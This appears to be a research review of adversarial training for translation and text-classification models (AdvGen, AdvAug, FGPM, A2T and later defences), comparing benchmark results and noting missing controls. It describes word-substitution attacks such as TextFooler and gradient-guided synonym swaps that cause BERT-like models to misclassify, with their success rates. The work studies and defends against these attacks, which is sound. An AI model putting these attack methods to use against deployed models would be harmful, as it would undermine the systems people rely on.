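AdvGen beat SwitchOut, the nearest thing to a random control in the 2019 experiments, by 1.48 points, but the methods differ in much more than the use of a gradient. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2018) designed SwitchOut to be as simple as possible. It draws replacements uniformly from the whole vocabulary, so most of them make no sense in the sentence, while AdvGen's candidates come from a language model. SwitchOut also varies the number of replacements. The probability of drawing n falls as e^(−n/τ), where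 τ controls how far the copies stray from the original. When SwitchOut changes a word in the translation, the decoder has to predict the changed word, whereas AdvGen always keeps the original translation as the correct answer.

AdvGen also benefited from the language-model losses. Without them it scored 46.61, which narrows the gap to 1.14 points. Better candidates and correct answers could explain the remaining difference.

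The SwitchOut experiments also give some reason to think that random swaps on the target side can produce much of the improvement. Wang and colleagues compared source-side SwitchOut with an earlier method that replaces random words only in the translation. The target-side method raised BLEU by 1.10, 0.85 and 0.91 points on three language pairs, while source-side SwitchOut raised it by 1.05, 0.13 and 0.70.

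Takase and Kiyono got different results when they trained English-German models with uniformly random swaps and averaged the scores over seven years of news texts. In their larger Transformer, source swaps raised the average from 26.88 to 27.27, decoder swaps barely changed it (26.89), and swaps on both sides raised it to 27.57. In the standard-sized Transformer, no placement changed the score by more than about 0.2. The advantage of decoder swaps therefore isn't general, though swapping on both sides helped in AdvGen's experiments and in the larger Transformer.

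On the 2014 news test that Cheng and colleagues also used, random swaps on both sides raised the larger model's score by 0.43 points, compared with 1.61 for AdvGen. The comparison is rough because the training data and scoring software differed, but it is consistent with a real benefit from AdvGen's more careful choice of words.

### Noisy tests that resemble the training

Cheng and colleagues tested robustness by replacing words in the validation sentences with words that had similar embeddings. They made 100 altered versions of each sentence and kept the one that a bidirectional language model rated best. With 15% of the words replaced, ordinary training scored 35.71, embedding noise 36.44, stability training 38.46 and AdvGen 39.89.

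These test sentences closely resemble AdvGen's training sentences, because a bidirectional language model helped to select words that fit the context in both. The test therefore shows that the model copes with a familiar kind of change, but it doesn't cover typing errors, slang or a change of subject. AdvGen led ordinary training by 4.18 points on noisy text, and over half of that lead was also present on clean text. From clean to noisy text, AdvGen lost 7.06 points, stability training 7.32 and ordinary training 8.88, so AdvGen's gain in robustness was fairly modest and only slightly larger than stability training's.

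### AdvAug: mixing the altered sentences

A year later, in *AdvAug*, the same group (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) criticised AdvGen's sentences as unnatural and not the best material for training a robust model. They kept AdvGen as a first step but stopped training on its sentences directly.

AdvAug takes two altered versions of the same sentence, x′ and x″, and mixes their embeddings position by position:

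```
mixed embedding = λ · e(x′_i) + (1 − λ) · e(x″_i)
```

AdvAug draws λ at random, and with the best settings λ usually lies between about 0.25 and 0.75. The mixture is a virtual sentence whose embeddings lie between those of real words, as with embedding noise. AdvAug also replaces the correct answer with a soft target, the probabilities that the current model gives to every possible word when it reads the clean sentence. A third change gradually drops the examples with the lowest losses, so that training concentrates on hard ones. AdvAug also mixes the embeddings of unrelated real sentence pairs, without swapping words or using gradients to choose them.

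| Training | Chinese-English validation | English-German test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 44.57 | 27.30 |
| AdvGen | 46.95 | 28.34 |
| AdvAug's mixing of real sentences only | 46.73 | 28.58 |
| Full AdvAug | 49.26 | 29.57 |

The full method clearly outperforms AdvGen. But mixing real sentences and using soft targets, without replacing any words, nearly matches AdvGen on Chinese-English and slightly exceeds it on English-German. It trails AdvGen by 0.27 and 0.72 points on two English-French tests. Much of AdvGen's improvement was therefore possible without word replacement.

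The altered sentences help within AdvAug. Training on clean text plus mixtures of altered sentences, without mixing real ones, scored 47.89 on Chinese-English. When Cheng and colleagues fed the model two altered sentences without mixing them, they saw no gain over AdvGen. The improvement must therefore come from how AdvAug uses the sentences, though the experiments don't separate the effect of mixing from that of the soft targets and the focus on hard examples. On AdvGen's noisy test, with 15% of the words replaced, AdvAug scored 41.76, which is 7.50 points below its clean score. AdvGen lost slightly less, so AdvAug's higher noisy score reflects better translation overall.

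AdvAug took about 3.3 times as long as ordinary training, even though the group had stopped training target-side language models to save time.

### A failed reproduction

Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant (2021), in *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation*, wrote their own version of AdvGen and could not reproduce its English-German results, even though they discussed crucial parts of their code with AdvGen's author. They don't say how far short they fell, and a failed reproduction doesn't show which side made a mistake. Still, the only evidence for the gains on the larger of AdvGen's two benchmarks is the original group's own report.

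Their version also ran 3.5 times slower than ordinary training, while Cheng and colleagues reported an overhead of at most 20%. The 20% probably covers only generating the altered sentences. Training on those sentences takes another forward and backward pass, and the two language models together are about twice the size of the translation model.

AdvGen did better on a small German-English collection of about 200,000 sentence pairs. Ordinary training scored 33.5, random swaps 34.0 and AdvGen 34.9. This independent result suggests that AdvGen can beat random swaps, although Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant caution that almost any technique against overfitting helps on so little data. The AdvGen run took 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 3 for ordinary training.

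Their own method, Masked Adversarial Generation, doesn't compute a gradient for each sentence and pick words from it. It trains a second network, the generator, to produce the swaps. The generator is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words, and it reads the source sentence and its translation together. Its training objective rewards it for likely words and for a high translation loss:

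```
generator's loss = masked-word loss − γ · translation loss on the altered pair
```

Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step that normally blocks the gradient. The method replaces it with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax, so the gradient of the translation loss can pass through the chosen words and adjust the generator. One forward and one backward pass then train both networks, and training takes 1.5 times as long as usual. On the small collection, the method scored 35.0, about the same as AdvGen.

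Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant point out that the earlier papers had left out two obvious controls, random swapping under the same conditions and a larger batch. The larger batch matters because adding an altered copy of every sentence doubles the number of sentences in each update. They ran both controls for English-German. The last two columns below give consistency, the BLEU overlap between a model's translations of the original and altered sentences.

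| Training | Clean BLEU | Consistency, 10% of words swapped | Consistency, character edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 26.1 | 46.7 | 28.3 |
| Ordinary, double batch | 26.7 | 45.9 | 27.4 |
| Random swaps | 26.4 | 49.4 | 29.6 |
| Generator with γ = 0 | 26.9 | 47.7 | 28.7 |
| Generator with γ = 1 | 26.8 | 52.1 | 31.4 |

Doubling the batch accounts for almost all of the gain on clean text. Setting γ to zero, so that the generator no longer tries to raise the translation loss, changes the clean score by only 0.1. The adversarial signal mainly improves consistency, by 4.4 points for swapped words and 2.7 for character edits. The gain on character edits is more persuasive because the swapped words in this test came from a language model and so resemble the generator's own, while the character edits do not.

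### Later work on translation

*Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) came closer to a matched test of the gradient. Tan, Ding and colleagues started with two trained models, one translating into English and one translating back, that shared an embedding table for the source language. They used gradient steps to shift this table, making the first model worse while keeping the second accurate, which aimed to preserve the source's meaning. They then replaced tokens with the word nearest to the shifted embedding. A control model trained on replacements from the unshifted table, with the same probabilities of replacing or deleting a token.

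On test sentences with 30% replacement noise, the control model lost 15% of its clean BLEU score on Chinese-English, 40% on German-English and 46% on French-English. The simplest gradient version lost 12%, 37% and 45%. This small advantage is some evidence for the gradient method, because the test noise came from the control's own replacement procedure, which should have favoured the control. The advantage was smaller on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. Only Chinese showed a clear benefit, and the relative losses for German and French were within one percentage point of the control's.

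Such training may also be less necessary now. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, added typing errors to source sentences and estimated how many COMET points each model would lose if every word contained one. For English-French with two neighbouring letters swapped, the estimated loss was 71 points for a conventional single-pair model, 22 for the multilingual model NLLB, 19 for the language model Tower and 4 for GPT-3.5, although all four scored within about a point of each other on clean text. None of the open models had special robustness training. Peters and Martins couldn't fully explain the difference, since another large multilingual model did nearly as badly as the conventional ones. The results weaken the original case for AdvGen, which was that translation models break under small changes, although they concern typing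 errors rather than word substitutions.

Random replacement is still used for languages and tasks with little data. *From Scarcity to Efficiency* (2025) applies SwitchOut-style swaps to African-language translation, replacing from 10% to 100% of the tokens. In Vietnamese speech translation, *PiDA* (2026) reports that random substitutions helped about as much as adding real speech-recognition errors to clean training text, with BLEU scores of 27.45 and 27.43, respectively.

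Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) also use gradient-guided swaps in translation, but to write harder tests. Their paper, *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, takes the gradient from a model that predicts how well a text will translate. They shortlist 200 swaps by gradient, measure a random sample of them, and keep the best 50 texts for the next round. A second search then replaces more tokens to make the result fluent. One news sentence, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today", became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

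That would be useless as a training example with its old translation, but it is a legitimate test because the models translate the new sentence from scratch, so the old translation doesn't have to stay correct. An automatic quality score for the translations fell from 0.93 to 0.82, compared with 0.86 when a language model was asked to replace two words. Some of the difficulty may come from odd English, since human raters found the altered texts less grammatical and less plausible than the originals.

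## FGPM: letting the gradient choose among synonyms

AdvGen's language model could offer "she" as a replacement for "he" because both words fit the sentence. The Fast Gradient Projection Method (FGPM) allows only listed synonyms and uses the gradient to choose among them. Wang and colleagues developed it in 2020 for text classifiers and wanted it to be fast enough to produce new altered texts throughout training.

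### Building the synonym lists

The simplest way to find synonyms is to look up a word's nearest neighbours in a public set of word vectors such as GloVe, but the neighbours can include opposites. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive".

Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts the vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It minimises the sum of three penalties, where d is one minus the cosine similarity of two vectors:

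```
for each antonym pair:          max(0, 1 − d(u, w))
for each synonym pair:          d(u, w)
for each pair of neighbours:    max(0, d_new(i, j) − d_old(i, j))
```

The antonym penalty pushes opposites apart until their vectors are perpendicular, and the synonym penalty pulls synonyms together. The last penalty keeps words that were close in the original space from moving apart, which preserves what the vectors captured from real text. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

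The list no longer contains opposites, but it still includes "afford", which is not a synonym. Each word also has the same vector in every context. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) shows that the candidates for "sets" therefore include "betting" and "gambling". The later training method A2T uses the same kind of list.

FGPM accepts every word within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted space. For vectors of length 1, this means a cosine similarity of at least 0.875. The limit comes from Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), whose defence in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* gives all the words in a group of synonyms the same code. They chose 0.5 by experiment, as a compromise between accuracy on ordinary text and robustness, so the limit is based on classifier performance, not on whether readers accepted the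 synonyms.

### Choosing the synonym and the position

FGPM lists synonyms for every word in the original text before making any swaps. A backward pass then computes the gradient at each position. For each word, FGPM picks the synonym with the highest first-order score, then makes the one swap that scores highest across the whole text. If the classifier now gives a wrong answer and fewer than 25% of the words have changed, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, FGPM computes new gradients and makes another swap, up to a fixed number of rounds.

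FGPM can replace the word at a position more than once, but it always chooses from the original word's synonym list. Without this rule, a chain of near-synonyms could end far from the original meaning.

### Speed and strength

Wang and colleagues compared FGPM with other synonym attacks on 200 test articles from AG's News. The target was a small convolutional network, which detects patterns in short sequences of words and classified 87.5% of the articles correctly before any attack. One of the other attacks, greedy exact search, runs the classifier on every permitted swap and keeps the most damaging one.

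| Attack | Seconds for 200 articles | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient signs only | 74 | 72.0% |
| Greedy exact search | 276 | 45.5% |
| Greedy search weighted by word importance (PWWS) | 122 | 37.5% |
| Genetic search | 965 | 30.0% |
| FGPM | 8 | 37.5% |

The attack in the first row is the 2016 sign-matching method of Papernot and colleagues, limited to synonyms. It also uses the gradient but does far less damage, so the size of the slopes seems to matter as well as their signs.

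FGPM did more damage than greedy exact search in all nine combinations of three networks and three datasets, which is surprising because FGPM only estimates the effect of each swap, while greedy search measures it. Wang and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that picking the swap that lowers confidence most right away doesn't always lead to the best combination of swaps. Genetic search, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines them, was stronger than FGPM in all nine cases but far slower.

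At these speeds, altering all 120,000 training articles once would take FGPM 80 minutes, greedy exact search 46 hours and genetic search almost a week. Training has to repeat this on every pass through the data, so only FGPM is practical. Even so, Yang, Wang and He (2022), from the same laboratory, report in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial training with such fast attacks takes dozens of times as long as ordinary training.

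### Logit pairing

Wang and colleagues added a term called logit pairing to the weighted loss on clean and altered texts. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives each label before converting them into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had introduced the idea for images in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). With F for the logits, the added term is:

```
λ · ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖
```

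The pairing term has a weight λ of 0.5, and α, which balances the losses on the clean and altered texts, is also 0.5. Suppose a classifier gives the topics world, sports, business and science the logits (4, 1, 0, 0) for an article on world news, and (2, 1, 2, 0) for its altered copy. The probability of the correct topic falls from 0.92 to 0.40. The losses for the two texts are 0.08 and 0.92, which together contribute 0.50 after weighting. The logits differ by (2, 0, −2, 0), a vector of length 2.83, so the pairing term adds 1.41 after weighting by λ. In this example, training mostly pushes the model to give both texts the same scores, including the scores for wrong topics.

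### What the swaps and the pairing each contributed

Wang and colleagues also trained some models without the pairing term and others with it but without the label loss on the altered text. The table gives accuracy under FGPM attack for the convolutional network and two recurrent networks, an LSTM that processes words in order and a Bi-LSTM that processes them in both directions. Clean accuracy is for the convolutional network on the full test set.

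| Training | Clean | Convolutional | LSTM | Bi-LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 37.5% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
| Altered texts with their labels | 92.3% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| Altered texts with labels and pairing | 91.8% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Pairing without labels on altered texts | 92.1% | 40.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% |

On the convolutional network, training on the altered texts adds 40.5 points and pairing adds another 10, while clean accuracy falls by half a point. Pairing adds 5 points on the LSTM and only 1 on the Bi-LSTM, which is two articles out of 200. Changing the weights α and λ moved the convolutional network's score by up to 2.5 points, so differences of that size mean little.

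As with AdvGen, there was no control model trained with words drawn at random from the same lists, so the 40.5 points may not all be due to the gradient.

The last row suggests that pairing alone does almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with another result from Wang and colleagues. When they kept the pairing but reduced the weight of the label loss on altered texts to 0.1, the convolutional network still scored 86.5%. A jump from 40.0% to 86.5% is very large for such a small weight. The 40.0% may come from how they set up the pairing-only variant, in which case pairing could contribute more than the table suggests.

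Research on images gives another reason for caution. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network trained this way and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that a variant that pairs unaltered images made harmful changes harder to find by gradient but did not make the network truly robust. This effect is less likely to explain the result here, because greedy and genetic searches, which don't use gradients, also left the defended convolutional network at 88.0% accuracy.

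### Longer texts

The standard error of accuracy on 200 articles is 2 to 3 points, so the test shows that the benefit is large but not exactly how large. Wang and colleagues tested only small networks and did not extend the training method to BERT.

Yang and colleagues later tested FGPM training with pairing on IMDB film reviews, attacking a convolutional network on 1,000 of them. Clean accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 89.7% for ordinary training. Three search attacks reduced it to between 63.6% and 66.8%, while the undefended network's accuracy fell below 3%. The protection is still substantial, but the attacks lowered accuracy by about 20 points, compared with one point on AG's News. The average review is more than six times as long as a news article, which gives an attacker many more words to swap.

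### When the attacker uses other synonyms

The FGPM attack in the original test used the same synonym lists as the training. The other attacks probably did too, since Wang, Jin and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors to find synonyms for all the attacks and defences in their 2019 paper. A real attacker could use a different thesaurus or a language model.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much this matters for three other defences that rely on synonym lists. SAFER averages a model's predictions over many copies of a text with random synonym swaps, while DNE and ASCC train on blends of a word's embedding with those of its synonyms. Li and colleagues applied these defences to BERT on AG's News and attacked the models with TextFooler, a greedy synonym search. Undefended BERT scored 19.1% under this attack.

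| Defence | Trained with the attacker's synonyms | Trained with other synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

When the defenders did not have the attacker's synonym list, each defence lost between 54% and 63% of its gain over undefended BERT. The attacker used counter-fitted vectors and the defenders used plain GloVe, but about 70% of the words in the defenders' lists also appeared in the attacker's. For those words, the attacker's lists contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. The share of the attacker's synonyms that the defenders covered would be more informative, and it may be much lower because the attacker could try up to 50 synonyms per word. FGPM training was not part of the benchmark, but it depends on a synonym list in the same way.

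### Fast Adversarial Training

Training with embedding noise avoids this dependence because it needs no synonyms. *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2025) reduces the computation such training requires. Earlier versions built up the noise over several gradient steps, each with its own backward pass. Yang, Liu and He found that noise from a single step had the same sign as multi-step noise in over 90% of coordinates. The signs for a given text also stayed mostly the same from one epoch (a pass through the data) to the next. Their method therefore takes one step, starting from small random noise with the signs of the previous epoch's noise.

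Each text then needs two backward passes per epoch, one to create the noise and one to update the weights, compared with six for five-step noise. Thirty epochs of the new method therefore take about as long as ten epochs with five-step noise. The scores below are BERT's accuracy under attack by TextFooler. QNLI is a dataset for judging whether a passage answers a question.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Five-step noise, 10 epochs | Fast method, 10 epochs | Fast method, 30 epochs |
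| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 24.5% | 26.3% | 37.8% | 70.8% |
| AG's News | 20.5% | 37.2% | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| QNLI | 5.3% | 28.1% | 29.1% | 48.3% |

Clean accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of ordinary training on all three datasets. Most of the gain comes from the extra epochs. On IMDB, five-step noise nearly matched the fast method when it also ran for 30 epochs, but this took about three times as long.

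The fast method also did better than ASCC, which trains with synonyms. On IMDB with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the fast method scored 74.4% under TextFooler and ASCC scored 51.9%. The fast method was weaker against other attacks. An attack with full access to the model's gradients reduced BERT's accuracy to 46.8% on IMDB and 26.5% on AG's News, and one that also rephrases sentences reduced it to 8.8% on IMDB. Yang, Liu and He did not compare their method with FGPM training, so these results don't show whether noise or gradient-chosen synonyms protect better for the same computation.

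### Growth-bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train on neither altered texts nor noise. They calculate a growth-bound matrix M, in which each entry M_ij is an upper limit on how steeply output i of a network layer can change with input coordinate j, whatever the input. If a swap changes the input by d, the output can change by at most:

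```
|F_i(x + d) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij · |d_j|
```

The training objective penalises the sum of the matrix's entries. This penalty makes the layer less steep for every text, so it needs no synonym list during training, whereas FGPM finds the steepest permitted direction for one text.

On IMDB, the growth-bound convolutional network scored 90.2% on clean reviews, 76.3% under PWWS, 76.6% under genetic search and 84.3% under particle swarm, another population-based search. The corresponding scores for FGPM training with pairing were 85.0%, 63.6%, 66.8% and 64.7%. The attacks on the growth-bound model took their synonyms from three sources: the dictionary WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet, a database of word meanings.

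The comparison has weaknesses. The scores for earlier defences are identical to those that Yang and colleagues published in 2022, so Bouri and Saoud probably copied them rather than rerunning the attacks under their own settings. They also left out the best method in that paper, which pulls the embeddings of synonyms together during training. It scored 81.1% under PWWS and 81.4% under genetic search, higher than the growth-bound method. Bouri and Saoud describe their 84.3% as certified accuracy, but it is accuracy under one attack, which doesn't prove that no other swap would fool the model.

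They also report that their method raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 10.3% to 90.6%, only 1.5 points below its clean accuracy. Most of their comparison figures match the benchmark by Li and colleagues, but they list SAFER at 9.5%, while the benchmark lists it at 39.5%. Such a large improvement needs an independent test.

A follow-up, *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), adds a penalty that also limits the second derivatives, the curvature that the first-order score ignores. The convolutional network's reported accuracy under the three attacks rose to 80.3%, 83.0% and 92.3%, but its clean accuracy fell to 79.4%. The new attack scores count only reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack, so as a share of all reviews they come to about 64%, 66% and 73%. The 2025 scores appear to count every sampled review. If so, the added penalty made this network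 worse on both clean and attacked text.

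## A2T: using the gradient to choose which words to replace

A2T, short for Attacking to Training, uses the gradient only to choose which words to replace, while FGPM also uses it to choose the synonyms. A2T ranks the words by the size of the gradient at each one and attacks them in that order. For each word, it tries synonyms on the model and measures the result to find a replacement. Yoo and Qi (2021) designed the method for BERT and RoBERTa in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. Both models are far larger than the networks that Wang and colleagues trained with FGPM.

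### Ranking words by the size of the gradient

A2T starts with one forward and one backward pass on the original text. The importance of a word is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates at that word:

```
importance of word i = ‖g_i‖₁ = |g_i1| + |g_i2| + ...
```

If the model splits a word into pieces, A2T averages over the pieces.

In the earlier example, "a good film", the gradient at "good" was (−0.8, 0.3), which gives an importance of 1.1. Suppose the gradient is (0.2, −0.1) at "film" and (0.05, 0.05) at "a". Their importances are then 0.3 and 0.1, so A2T attacks "good" first.

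Unlike the first-order score, the importance doesn't depend on the replacement word. It only limits how much a swap can raise the estimated loss. If a swap moves each coordinate of the embedding by at most 0.5, the increase is at most half the importance. The available synonyms may raise the loss by much less. For example, if "good" ranked highest and "great" were its only permitted synonym, the swap would make the review easier for the model.

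### Finding the replacement

The rest of the search is a series of trials on the model:

1. Take the most important word that A2T has not yet tried, and look up its 20 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors.
2. Discard every neighbour that breaks one of the constraints below.
3. Run the model on the text with each remaining neighbour in place, and keep the version that gives the correct label the lowest probability.
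4. Stop if the model now gives a wrong answer. Otherwise, return to step 1.

A2T never recomputes the gradient, so the swaps it has made don't change the order in which it tries the remaining words. The published algorithm also makes the best available swap even when that swap doesn't hurt the model, as with "great".

Yoo and Qi set four constraints. The new word must be the same part of speech as the old one, and the two words' counter-fitted vectors must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The whole altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original, as measured by DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. A2T may change at most 10% of the words, or two words in a 20-word sentence. HotFlip's word-level trial used the same 0.8 threshold, but that threshold probably leaves A2T more candidates because counter-fitting pulls synonyms together.

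### The cost

A2T is similar to TextFooler but faster. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn and running the model on the remaining text, which takes one forward pass per word. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports that the number of model runs grows almost linearly with the length of the text, at two to eight runs per word.

Yoo and Qi timed three attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews, with BERT as the target.

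| Attack | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 17,268 |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 |
| A2T | 5,988 |

Gradient ranking accounts for three-quarters of the time saved. Much of the rest probably comes from DistilBERT, which needs a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder and does less computation.

At six seconds per review, attacking every batch is still too slow, and the sentence encoder uses memory that the model needs. A2T therefore generates its examples once per epoch. After one epoch of ordinary training, it shuffles the training set and attacks the texts one at a time, running the model at most 200 times for each. It keeps only the altered texts that fool the model and stops when their number reaches 20% of the training set. It then trains for an epoch on the original and altered texts, weighting their losses equally, and repeats the procedure twice.

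This is a compromise between generating examples once and generating them constantly. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that searching for new examples throughout training protected models best but made training 20 to 270 times slower. *MixAT* (2025), which trains large language models to resist harmful requests, also protected them better with attacks generated during training than with attacks prepared in advance.

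### Comparison with ordinary augmentation

Yoo and Qi compared A2T with two methods that produce new training texts without looking for hard ones. *SSMBA* (Ng, Cho and Ghassemi, 2020) hides some of a text's words, replaces a few others at random, and uses a masked language model to fill in or correct them. The new text keeps the old label or gets one from a model trained on the original data. Back-translation paraphrases a text by translating it into another language, here German, and back into English. Both methods supplied about as many new texts as A2T.

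The table gives the success rate of the A2T attack on BERT. The short reviews are single sentences about films, Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and the task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training | IMDB | Short reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| A2T | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| SSMBA | 29.5% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 51.0% |
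| Back-translation | 33.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% | 48.3% |

On IMDB, SSMBA achieves almost half of A2T's reduction without any search, and back-translation about a third. On the other datasets they achieve little.

The comparison favours A2T because the test uses the same attack as A2T's training. Yoo and Qi also tested a variant called A2T-MLM, which takes its candidates from BERT's masked language model instead of a synonym list. Against this attack, SSMBA did better than A2T on IMDB. With RoBERTa, the attack succeeded on 81.5% of reviews after ordinary training, 69.8% after A2T and 57.0% after SSMBA. SSMBA's training texts also contain words chosen by a masked language model, so each method seems to protect best against changes like its own. On the other three datasets, A2T still did slightly better than SSMBA against this attack.

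### Protection against other attacks

A fairer test uses attacks that weren't part of the training. Yoo and Qi used TextFooler and three others. BAE takes its replacement words from a masked language model, PWWS takes them from WordNet, and particle swarm search takes them from HowNet. Each cell shows an attack's success rate on BERT after ordinary training, followed by the rate after A2T.

| Attack | IMDB | Short reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
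| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Yoo and Qi emphasise that A2T and A2T-MLM lowered attack success rates in all but five of 64 cases, but many of the reductions are tiny. On IMDB, every attack's success rate fell by 14 to 27 points, while on the other datasets only one fell by more than 10. The increase for TextFooler against BERT on Yelp is small enough to be chance, but the training still gave BERT no measurable protection there. With RoBERTa, the rate fell from 74.5% to 68.7%.

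One concern about FGPM was that training on one synonym list might not protect against attacks that use another. The IMDB results for PWWS and particle swarm partly ease that concern. The TextFooler result is less encouraging, because TextFooler uses the same kind of synonyms as A2T and still fooled the trained model on two reviews in three. One likely reason is that TextFooler has no 10% limit on the share of words it can change. In its original test on SNLI, against an older model, it changed 18% of the words on average.

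A2T protects a model much less when the attacker can adapt to it. For each attack, Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 texts that had fooled the ordinary BERT and tested the A2T-trained one on them. On IMDB, the trained model classified 94% of the TextFooler texts correctly. But a new TextFooler search against the trained model itself succeeded 66% of the time.

### Synonym lists or a masked language model

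A2T and A2T-MLM rank words the same way, so comparing them shows how much the source of the replacements matters. The table gives BERT's clean accuracy.

| Training | IMDB | Short reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.97% | 85.40% | 96.34% | 90.29% |
| A2T | 94.49% | 85.61% | 96.68% | 90.16% |
| A2T-MLM | 93.05% | 83.80% | 95.85% | 87.87% |

A2T corrects about 130 mistakes on IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, while A2T-MLM adds about 230. A2T-MLM lowers accuracy on all four datasets, and the pattern is the same for RoBERTa. A2T's gains are less consistent on text from other sources. For example, BERT trained on short film reviews scored 90.60% on Yelp with ordinary training but 88.45% with A2T.

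Yoo and Qi attribute the difference to changed meanings. As in AdvGen, words that a language model rates as likely don't always mean the same as the originals. The large loss on SNLI fits this explanation, because replacing one word, such as "outside" with "inside", can change whether one sentence follows from another. The evidence is indirect, since nobody read the altered texts to check their meanings. A2T-MLM also lacks the 0.8 limit on word similarity, so a stricter filter might have avoided some of the damage.

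Changed meanings would also distort the measured success rates. If a swap reverses a review's meaning, a model that changes its answer is right, but the test counts the change as a successful attack. Yoo and Qi suspect that this is why A2T-MLM fools RoBERTa more often than BERT on IMDB (81.5% against 76.6%), although RoBERTa is more accurate and resists A2T better. Some of the robustness gained from A2T-MLM training may therefore not be real. That training cut the attack's success on SNLI from 77.9% to 37.1%, and part of the drop could come from BERT learning to ignore words that matter.

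A2T-MLM is still used as a test. *WADBERT* (2026), which presents a detector of malicious web requests, compares five attacks on two datasets, and A2T-MLM had the highest success rate on both. The more successful attacks also tended to change more of the text and leave it less similar to the original.

### How much of the training data should be adversarial

With the usual setting of 20%, A2T adds one altered text for every five originals. Yoo and Qi varied this setting from 0 to 100% for BERT on IMDB. The model was most robust at 20%, and larger values made little difference.

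The result may be flat because A2T keeps only successful attacks and goes through the training set at most once per epoch. If about 43% of attacks succeed, as they did against the ordinary model, any setting above 43% produces the same number of altered texts. Attacks also succeed less often as training makes the model more robust. At the final rate of 12.7%, attacking all 20,000 training reviews would produce about 2,500 altered texts, but the 20% setting requires 4,000. The test therefore gives little information about training sets in which half the texts or more are adversarial.

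*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) did reach such shares when training a model to find answers in a passage. Its adversarial examples contained an added sentence that suggested a wrong answer, written without using a gradient. The scores are the percentages of questions that a small model with 14 million weights answered exactly correctly.

| Adversarial share | Passages with a misleading sentence | Clean passages |
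| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.99 | 78.16 |
| 10% | 64.78 | 63.54 |
| 20% | 66.57 | 62.85 |
| 30% | 50.90 | 50.19 |
| 40% | 47.02 | 48.82 |
| 50% | 45.62 | 44.87 |

The best share is again 20%, as with A2T, but this is weak evidence for a general rule. Performance on clean passages fell by nearly 15 points even with the 10% mix, far more than in any of the A2T experiments, so something other than the share probably hurt performance. The pool had only 1,779 adversarial examples, and larger shares may have left less clean text in the mix.

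With a 20% share, a model eight times as large improved from 68.90 to 88.43 on misleading passages and from 85.46 to 89.97 on clean ones. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that 20% is best at both sizes, but they tried no other share on the larger model.

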